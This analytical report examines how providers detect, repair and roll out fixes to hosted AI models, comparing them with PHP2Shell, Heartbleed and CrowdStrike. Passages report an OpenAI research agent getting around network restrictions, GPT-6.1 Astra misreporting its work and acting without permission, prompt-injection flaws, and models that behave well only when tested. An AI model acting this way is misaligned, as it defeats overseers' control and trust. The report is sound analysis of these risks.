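Few of these faults affected every user at once. Claude's misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service and 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The corrupted output and the compiler fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. The caching bug affected only people who left a session idle for an hour. When xAI froze Grok's account on X in July, people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The lower reasoning default came closest to affecting everyone, at least among Claude Code users who never changed the setting.

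How long a fault lasted can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it did. Claude's misrouting affected about 0.8% of requests for 24 days, then a higher and varying share for six days. If traffic was steady and the share averaged just 4% over those six days, they produced more bad answers than the previous 24. A fault that affects only some requests does less damage, but it is also harder to find, because for every user who complains, many others report that everything works.

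### Is noticing the slow part?

People who run these services often assume that a fault is slow to notice and quick to reverse. The table can be used to check this assumption. "Detection" means the point when the provider knew what was wrong, usually well after the first complaint. "Up to" marks cases where the provider published only the date of the repair.

| Fault | Began | Days to detection | Further days to repair |
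| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | 24–30 | 0–6, then 14 more on Bedrock |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 Aug 2025 | Up to 2.4 (Opus 4.1) | 5 more for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude: compiler fault | 26 Aug 2025 | Up to 9 (Haiku 3.5), 17 (Opus 3) | Under 1 (Opus 3) |
| Claude Code: harness fault | 26 Jan 2026 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning default | 4 Mar 2026 | A few | About 30 |
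| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | More than 7 | Under 8 |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 Apr 2026 | Up to 4 | Under 1 |
| Grok: unauthorised prompt | 14 May 2025 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Grok: old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.4 |
| GPT-5: broken autoswitcher | 7 Aug 2025 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Codex: start-up fault | 1 Oct 2025 | 99 | 1 |
| Codex: GPT-5.5 faults | About 14 May 2026 | Up to 2 | Under 1 |

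The assumption holds up fairly well for faults that make answers worse without stopping them. The Codex start-up fault is the extreme case, and the GPT-4o update also took longer to diagnose than to roll back. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic linked Opus 3 to the compiler fault in its public log and, only ten minutes later, reported there that engineers had dealt with every known cause. "Diagnosing" would be more accurate than "noticing", though, because users noticed Claude's problems within days and most of the delay came from working out which change was responsible.

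Some fixes were slower. Anthropic knew early on what people disliked about the lower reasoning default but took a month to decide to reverse it. Its fix for the misrouting was ready on 4 September 2025, but the rollout finished on 16 September on its own service and on 18 September on Bedrock. The corrupted output continued to affect Sonnet 4 for five days after Anthropic rolled back the same change for Opus 4.1.

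The order reverses when a model returns errors instead of bad answers, because software can count errors. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail. Anthropic posted a notice within six minutes and took almost two more hours to end the problem, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). In an outage on 24 August, the notice took 16 minutes and the repair another two and a half hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). In one on 22 September, the notice took 7 minutes and the repair another 73, according to a second Anthropic log also titled *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

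The detection times in the table are probably shorter than those for quality faults in general, because the table can only include faults that somebody eventually traced. The 99-day Codex fault is included only because one user investigated after OpenAI had published its findings.

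## How one repair reaches every user

Finding the cause of a fault in a hosted model can take weeks, but users get the repair without doing anything. Providers publish little about how they make repairs, so the steps below are based on known incidents and ordinary software practice. A given company may do them differently.

### From a complaint to a confirmed repair

Suppose a chatbot starts telling people that ibuprofen is safe to take with any blood-pressure tablet. This is false, since ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and taking it with some of these tablets can damage the kidneys. A pharmacist notices the error and sends the conversation to the chatbot's provider.

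Someone at the provider has to decide whether the report is worth pursuing, and many reports are not. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives figures for ordinary software. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Between July and October 2026, its security team published 15 flaws and also dealt with more than 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier one or described something the team could not reproduce.

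The next step is to reproduce the fault. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that the team judges a report only after a member has read it and tried to reproduce it. Reproducing a fault is harder with a language model, because the same question can get a different answer each time. The engineers might ask the ibuprofen question 200 times, using the pharmacist's model version and system prompt, and get 30 bad answers. They can then remove one layer at a time. If the bad answers disappear when they switch off web search, a misleading page probably caused them, and the engineers don't need to change the weights.

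If the fault is in the weights, a proper repair will take a while, so the provider may first try a stopgap. The quickest is a new line in the system prompt, like the one OpenAI added overnight to make GPT-4o less flattering. In the ibuprofen case, the line might tell the model to mention the risk and suggest asking a pharmacist. This works best when the model can already give the right answer with a little prompting. The model may still not follow the line, especially late in a long conversation, and the line may change unrelated answers. It also reaches only people who use the provider's own app. A deployer that calls the model through the API usually writes its own system prompt, so its customers would keep getting the old answer.

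A classifier is a stronger stopgap, because it can block an answer whatever the main model has written. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of Claude on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get round its safety training. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% once classifiers checked the inputs and outputs. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing costs by about 24%. That is a good trade for blocking instructions on making a weapon, but a worse one for our ibuprofen fault, because a classifier can only stop the bad answer and the user still needs a good one. A service that handles a billion messages a day would also wrongly refuse up to 3.8 million more of them.

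For a lasting repair, engineers correct the model itself. They collect or write good answers to questions about drug combinations, train the model on them, and run the usual tests on the new weights before release.

Finally, the engineers have to confirm that the repair worked, and a few good answers are weak evidence. If the new model still failed 5% of the time, it would have a 36% chance of giving 20 good answers in a row. They would need 59 in a row to bring that chance below 5%. For a fault that appears once in a thousand answers, they would need about 3,000 in a row. They should also test other wordings and other drugs, in case the model has learned to handle only the sentence the pharmacist sent.

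After that they can remove the stopgap, though removing it is also risky. When Anthropic removed an old workaround in August 2025, it exposed the compiler fault that the workaround had been hiding.

### Why fixing one behaviour can disturb another

A programmer can often repair one function in ordinary software without changing the rest of the code. But the same weights in a model help produce its answers about ibuprofen, tax and poetry, so training that changes one kind of answer can change the others.

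An invented model with only two weights shows how this happens. Raising the first weight by one unit improves the ibuprofen answers by 2 points, but makes the model worse by 1 point at answering harmless medical questions without needless warnings. Raising the second weight by one unit improves both by 1 point. Training moves each weight in proportion to how much it helps. If the engineers train only on ibuprofen, the first weight rises by 2 units and the second by 1:

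- Ibuprofen answers: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 points better
- Harmless questions: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1 point worse

If they also train on examples of harmless questions and count both goals equally, each unit added to the first weight helps by 1 point overall, and each unit added to the second helps by 2, so training raises the first by 1 unit and the second by 2. The ibuprofen answers now improve by 4 points instead of 5, and the answers to harmless questions improve by 1.

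This is why engineers mix in examples of behaviour they want to keep. But they can only include behaviour they have thought of, and a real model has far more kinds of behaviour than anyone can list. Safety training, for example, has often made models refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

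The side effects can also be much stranger. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave people. The training was deliberately bad, so an ordinary repair is unlikely to have such dramatic effects. But the result suggests that engineers can't predict how far the effects of a narrow change will spread, and have to test for them.

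### Security flaws that providers closed themselves

The best evidence for central repair comes from security, where outside researchers often publish when they reported a flaw and when the provider fixed it. The three cases below all involved prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text it reads, such as an email, as instructions. Each flaw could have leaked private data.

Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and files, and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June. The company rated it critical, but said that it knew of no affected customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

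The security firm Radware reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August, about seven weeks later. Radware then found a way around part of the fix and reported the new flaw, ZombieAgent, on 26 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later, and Radware published its findings in January 2026.

This repair was very easy for customers. A company with 50,000 Copilot users did not have to find out which of them were at risk, test a patch or get anyone to restart a laptop.

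The repairs were still slow to make. Central control means a finished repair reaches every user sooner, but it does little to help in the months before the repair is ready, when every customer has the flaw and most don't know it. ZombieAgent also shows that a provider can block one attack route without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

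### When every owner has to patch: PHP in October 2026

Unlike an update to a hosted AI model, a new version of PHP reaches a website only when the site's operator or hosting company installs it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security firm Calif and OpenAI each reported how serious it was on 11 August 2026. The repair took another 71 days. That was less time than Microsoft needed for EchoLeak and slightly less than OpenAI needed for ZombieAgent, but the cases differed in what happened after the repair.

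The developers had planned to give the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). But identifiers for the flaws began circulating online on 20 October. Somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier, because *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October.

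*PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) reported that, according to the PHP team, only updating gave complete protection. Many organisations therefore closed their sites until they could patch them. The Netherlands took down its government portal and its DigiD login system, and Finland took all its public-facing government services offline, according to 林 (2026) in *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*. Japanese banks also went offline, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down several systems as a precaution. Its status page marked the maintenance as complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). That was about ten hours after the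 release.

Well-organised owners were nearly as quick as a central provider. The hosting company DreamHost updated its entire network, according to a notice quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, so its customers got the repair much as users of a hosted model do. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours. He credits a tool that already listed which server ran which version. He is promoting that tool, but the point is plausible, because an owner who must first find out what is installed will lose time.

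Owners running PHP 8.1 or older could not simply update. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for four newer branches of PHP but none for these versions. Deniz says the developers published only minimal source code changes for three of the older versions, which an owner would have to build and install separately. On 30 October, nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that much of the internet was still vulnerable. On 19 November owners had to patch again, because PHP released seven more critical fixes, including one for an incomplete PHP2Shell repair, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

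The damage was smaller than many people had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by the morning of 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries on its decoy servers and other monitoring equipment. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had made easy to attack. There was no sign of mass exploitation. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

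By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. But the limited damage is weak evidence that owners patched fast enough. Whittaker points out that the flaws were hard to exploit, which probably protected many sites whose owners did nothing.

### How quickly owners install a patch

Better measurements exist for Heartbleed, an earlier flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use for encryption. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, and Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly over the following weeks for *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). The figures below cover only the websites among the million most popular that supported encrypted connections.

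| Time after disclosure | Share of these sites still vulnerable |
| --- | --- |
| At disclosure | 24–55% (estimated) |
| 2 days | 11% |
| Almost 2 months | 3% |

Most owners acted very quickly, but progress nearly stopped after about two weeks. Between one in 18 and one in 8 of the sites that were vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable almost two months later. These were popular sites and Heartbleed was widely reported, so owners of ordinary machines probably patch ordinary flaws less reliably. Some owners only needed to be told that their systems were vulnerable. Operators the researchers emailed were 47% more likely to patch than a group they had not yet contacted.

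In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa and colleagues used five years of data from 8.4 million personal computers to track patches for 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, such as browsers and document readers. By the time attackers had a working exploit, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable machines had the patch. Programs that updated themselves did significantly better.

The update method also affects how many users get a new version. Duebendorfer and Frei compared four web browsers in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), using logs from Google's servers. Three weeks after a new version came out, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself in the background without asking, while Opera users had to download and install the whole program again. Duebendorfer worked at Google, which makes Chrome. Chrome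 was also new in 2009, and the people who chose it may have been unusually keen on new versions, but the gap between 97% and 24% is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

Any software that updates itself therefore has much of the advantage of a hosted model. Automatic updates still miss the last few percent of machines, which are switched off, forgotten or too old for the new version, and hosting closes that gap. Copies of published weights that never receive a repair are an extreme case of the same problem.

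### When the provider does not want to make the repair

A central repair depends on the provider agreeing that there is something to fix. In September 2025 the security firm FireTail told Google that Gemini would follow instructions hidden in text as characters that people cannot see. Google declined to treat this as a security flaw, saying that an attacker would also have to trick the user. That argument has some merit, since no company can protect users from every trick. However, FireTail found that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot resisted the same hidden text, so a defence was evidently possible.

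A customer who disagreed with Google could not repair Gemini. A deployer could strip invisible characters from text before sending it to the model, or move to another provider, but someone using the Gemini app could do little except be careful about what they pasted into it. Users can also do little about most faults when a provider is slow to repair them. Anthropic took a month to reverse Claude Code's lower reasoning default, but users could change that setting back themselves, which is not possible with most faults.

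Owners of separate copies still have part of this problem, because most depend on somebody else to write the patch. PHP's security team had several possible fixes after 2024, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's need for consensus and its lack of resources. But PHP's source code is public, so a company that knew of the flaw and had the right engineers could have written its own repair without waiting for the team. Gemini's users could not have repaired Gemini themselves, however skilled they were.

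## Testing and staged release

Users of a hosted model depend on the provider to catch a bad update early. Providers test a new version, and careful ones then release it in stages. A small share of users gets it first, and the provider widens the release only if nothing goes wrong.

### How a provider limits a bad change

Engineers usually start with regression tests. They run the old and new versions on the same stored requests and look for answers that got worse. This takes little time or money, but it finds only the faults somebody thought to test for.

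Staff then try the new version in their own work, where tasks are longer and messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations.

An A/B test on a small number of users comes next. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try a version and comment on it before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them instead of only clicking thumbs-down, but they are probably keener and more experienced than most users.

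The real release then begins with a small group, perhaps 1% of users, and a waiting period, because some faults take time to appear. Claude Code's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so it would not have appeared during a ten-minute wait. After that episode, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts.

During the wait, software can monitor measures such as the error rate and stop the release automatically if one crosses a limit. An alarm that needs a person to act on it may save much less time. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI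 now pauses such work automatically. Although this happened in research, a faulty public release can also keep running for hours if a person has to stop it.

If the new version turns out to be bad, the provider rolls it back. This should be easier early in a staged release, because the old version is still serving almost everyone. Moving 1% of users back would have put much less strain on OpenAI's servers than its full rollback of GPT-4o did.

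### Counting exposure

Exposure is the number of users who meet a fault multiplied by the days it lasts. In a staged release, the number of users changes, so engineers add up the stages:

Exposure = (users in stage 1 × days) + (users in stage 2 × days) + …

Suppose a hypothetical service has 1 billion users, and its new version has a fault that affects everyone who receives it. If the provider releases the version to everyone at once and needs four days to notice the fault, diagnose it and roll back, the exposure is 4 billion user-days. The provider could instead release the version to 1% of users for three days, then to 10% for three days, and then to everyone.

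| When the fault ends | Calculation, in millions | Exposure, in millions of user-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate release: after 4 days | 1,000 × 4 | 4,000 |
| Staged: at the end of the 1% stage | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| Staged: at the end of the 10% stage | 30 + 100 × 3 | 330 |
| Staged: 4 days after reaching everyone | 330 + 1,000 × 4 | 4,330 |

Catching the fault in the first stage cuts exposure by more than 99%. If both stages miss it, staging slightly increases exposure. If the 1% stage catches 60% of faults, the 10% stage catches another 30%, and both miss the remaining 10%, the average exposure is 550 million user-days, about a seventh of what immediate release would cause. Almost four-fifths of that exposure comes from the 10% of faults that both stages miss, so shrinking the first group further would achieve little.

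The table's figures also depend on a fault showing up as quickly in a small group as in a large one, which it often doesn't. Suppose the provider notices a fault only after 1,000 complaints, and one affected user in 100,000 complains each day. The provider then notices the fault after 100 million user-days on the new version, however many users have it. That takes less than two and a half hours if everyone has the new version, and ten days if 1% of users do, which is longer than the whole first stage in the table.

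Staged release reduces exposure mainly after a fault is detected. If diagnosis and rollback take two more days, they add 2 billion user-days of exposure when all 1 billion users have the fault, but only 20 million when 1% do. Diagnosis was the slow part for most of the Claude and Codex faults, so this saving is large.

### What a small test can detect

The engineers repairing the ibuprofen fault needed about 3,000 good answers in a row to be fairly sure that bad ones were rarer than one in a thousand. The same calculation applies to any rare harm. If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if no harm appears in *n* independent test conversations, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

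To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a provider needs about 300,000 conversations without it. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have nearly 10,000 harmful ones daily.

A large provider can easily collect 300,000 conversations. If each of the 10 million users in the 1% stage has one conversation a day, collecting them takes about 43 minutes. Checking them is harder, because a person reading one a minute would need 5,000 hours. The provider would probably use a classifier instead, but classifiers miss some harmful conversations. If the classifier catches only half of them, the test needs 600,000 conversations with none flagged.

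The conversations also have to be independent, and they are not if the harm depends on the user. A fault might be dangerous to only one person in 10,000, such as someone close to a mental health crisis. A test with 3,000 users has a 74% chance of including no such person, whether those users have 300,000 conversations in total or 3 million. A three-day test would also miss a harm that takes weeks of conversation to develop.

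Testing on more users doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did. In a hypothetical A/B test, users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the old model's rated answers and 72% of a more flattering model's. With 1,000 ratings for each model, the difference is 2 percentage points, give or take 4, so it could easily be chance. With 100,000 ratings each, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points. The provider is now sure that users prefer the new model, but knows no more about whether its advice is good.

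### Better on average, worse on some requests

An average can also hide requests that the old version handled well and the new one gets wrong. In this invented test of 1,000 questions, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 780 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 |

The new version fixes 70 questions and breaks 20. Those 20 are 2.5% of the questions the old version answered correctly. At that rate, if a company's process relies on 30 independent tasks that all worked before, there is a 53% chance that the update breaks at least one of them. The company may reasonably think the update is bad even though the model has improved overall.

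Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose testing each update both on a fixed set of regression cases and on fresh ones. They also define a drift statistic, the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is what the system does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. If an update makes a customer-service assistant approve refunds that it used to pass to staff, D rises and engineers know which requests to inspect. Some of these changes may be improvements.

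The statistic D does not account for the content of answers. If both versions answered all 1,000 questions in the table, D would be zero, even though 90 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. They offer a framework but report no experiments, and their formula assumes that each version always handles a given request the same way, which real models do not. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, one of two runs of the same version will be right and the other wrong about 18% of the time. Engineers should therefore first measure how much the old version's results vary between runs.

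Researchers have also tried to train models with fewer of these reversals, which they call negative flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues trained new image classifiers to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to images the old one had classified correctly. This reduces reversals without teaching the new model all of the old one's mistakes. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models by training a small add-on that makes an updated model more consistent with its predecessor. In the best case they report, an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut negative flips by up to 40%, which still leaves most of them. The method also needs tasks whose answers can be judged right or wrong, which is difficult for much of what people ask a chatbot.

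### OpenAI's release rules since 2025

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' judgement. It also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it had got worse in two ways, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

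Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence may therefore have caused both the improvement and one of the regressions, because a model that doesn't give up finishes more tasks but may also be less willing to stop and ask.

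The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch over behaviour, as it had promised. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the company confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The decision was also easier than the one in April 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, and OpenAI was already under pressure over agents that had exceeded their instructions. In April 2025, GPT-4o's results had looked good, and the only evidence against launching was some testers' unease. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would now stop a launch on unease alone.

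OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the current process, which has three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. According to 日本時事新聞, the company also replays recorded work from Codex, as a kind of regression test, to see how the new model tends to behave on real tasks. Staff can then use the model with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, while OpenAI monitors everything the model does. Before public release, the company runs more tests and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test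 the most capable models.

These stages would probably catch a model that lies about its work or exceeds its permissions. They may be less likely to catch a fault like GPT-4o's, because OpenAI's staff are not typical users and few of them are likely to ask a work tool whether to stop taking their medication. The scheme also treats public release as a single stage, so OpenAI would still have to widen that release gradually to keep such a fault from reaching everyone.

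The tests also have limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether models can tell they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every stage before public release.

More checking takes time and computing power. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says its stricter evidence requirements slow releases but give it more confidence in them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI eventually wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star".

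### CrowdStrike: an update without stages

The security company CrowdStrike showed what can happen when an update doesn't go to a small group first. Its Falcon software watches for attacks from deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent small files describing new patterns of attack to all customers at once, to keep up with fast-moving attackers.

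At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update file. The company's root-cause report, published that August, explains that the program was written to take 21 input values for a certain type of rule, but another part of the code supplied only 20. Earlier files had worked because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read that value. The new file contained the first rule that checked it, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automated checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 values.

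CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of the others crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. People often had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

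If withdrawing the file had restored every machine, the way a rollback restores a hosted model, total downtime would have been at most about 460,000 machine-days. It was 17 million machine-days if the average machine was down for two days.

A first stage of 1% would have limited the crash to roughly 85,000 machines. That stage could also have been very short, because computers began to fail almost as soon as they received the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when the files arrive.

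### When waiting does more harm

CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, and AI providers sometimes do too. When the version everyone is using is causing harm, releasing the fix in stages leaves most users with the fault while the provider monitors the first group.

If the service with 1 billion users stages a repair over the same six days, 990 million people go without it for the first three days and 900 million for the next three, which adds 5.67 billion user-days of the old fault. If the repair has a 10% chance of containing a new fault, and the stages catch faults as often as before, staging reduces the expected exposure to a new fault from 400 million user-days to 55 million. Staging therefore reduces the total expected harm only if a day of the new fault would harm a user more than 16 times as much as a day of the old one.

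For an ordinary improvement, waiting does little harm because the current version works well enough. A rollback is usually urgent but fairly safe, because the provider has recently served the older version to everyone. An untested repair for a dangerous fault is the hard case. The provider can shorten each stage to an hour, which in this example exposes users to the old fault for about 79 million user-days instead of 5.67 billion. An hour is long enough to catch crashes and a jump in errors, but usually too short to catch bad advice. A temporary instruction in the system prompt can also reduce the harm during the wait.

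Releasing a security fix for ordinary software in stages is risky, because attackers who get hold of the fix can study it and attack users who are still waiting for it. PHP's plan to supply the largest web hosts first carried this risk. The provider of a hosted model can stage a security fix with less risk, because the fix stays on the provider's servers and attackers can only guess at it from the model's answers.

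## Fixed versions, silent updates and what outsiders can detect

Staged release makes a bad update less likely to reach everyone, but a deployer may still want to check an update before using it. A bank that uses a hosted model to read loan applications, for example, has probably tuned its prompts to one version and built other software around that version's answers. It can often stay on that version by requesting a fixed snapshot.

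### Snapshots and aliases

A provider that offers a snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, promises to keep its weights the same until the snapshot is retired. The provider can switch an alias to newer weights, and the deployer's software starts using them without the deployer changing anything. Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that the company typically moved its aliases to a new release within a week, and advised deployers to use specific versions in finished products. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

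Model names can mislead. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in snapshot names starting with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer names move to the latest version.

A snapshot also keeps less of the service constant than many deployers might expect. Anthropic doesn't change the weights but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens. It says such a change is the most likely cause if a snapshot starts to behave differently. Its serving bugs in 2025 changed how snapshots behaved.

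OpenAI gives partial warning of updates through a "system fingerprint", a code its API can return to identify the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI has said that it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, which changes the code. A deployer could record the code with every answer and investigate when it changes. But *AI model fingerprints are not unique* describes how a developer sent four requests to the same GPT-3.5 model and got two different codes. Different servers were presumably running different configurations at the same time, so a new code did not necessarily mean an update.

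*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model's name can stop matching what a deployer tested. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves the same model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but a deployer that saw only the model's answers would not have known.

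### How much notice deployers get

A snapshot protects a deployer only until the provider retires it. The table lists the minimum notice that five companies say they give before retiring a generally available model. For each company, it also shows what happened to one model that Facchini had tested.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
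| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1: in service until at least September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed from its shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice |

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which gave users three months' notice. Its usual minimum is six months. OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given in this case. GPT-5 got exactly six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. Preview models can get as little as two weeks' notice.

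The companies publish these periods as policies in their documentation and can change them. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice before a particular model changed. The standard terms let customers leave, but that is little help to a bank that needs four months to test a replacement. The analysis covered only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms that are not public.

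### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as versions, release notes, retirement and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The seven hosts had a separate set of four questions, and six of the hosts met the criteria for three.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
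| --- | --- |
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that a deployer can fix | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of what each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

GPT-5 shows why the last row matters. OpenAI published about 40 pages on its safety, with results for systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But deployers request models by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document does not match its results to these names. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to tell them whether the model it now serves is the one it tested.

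Most providers announce new models reliably but say much less about changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine providers publish release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document how particular versions' behaviour has changed. None of the seven that also run a chatbot says which snapshot the chatbot uses.

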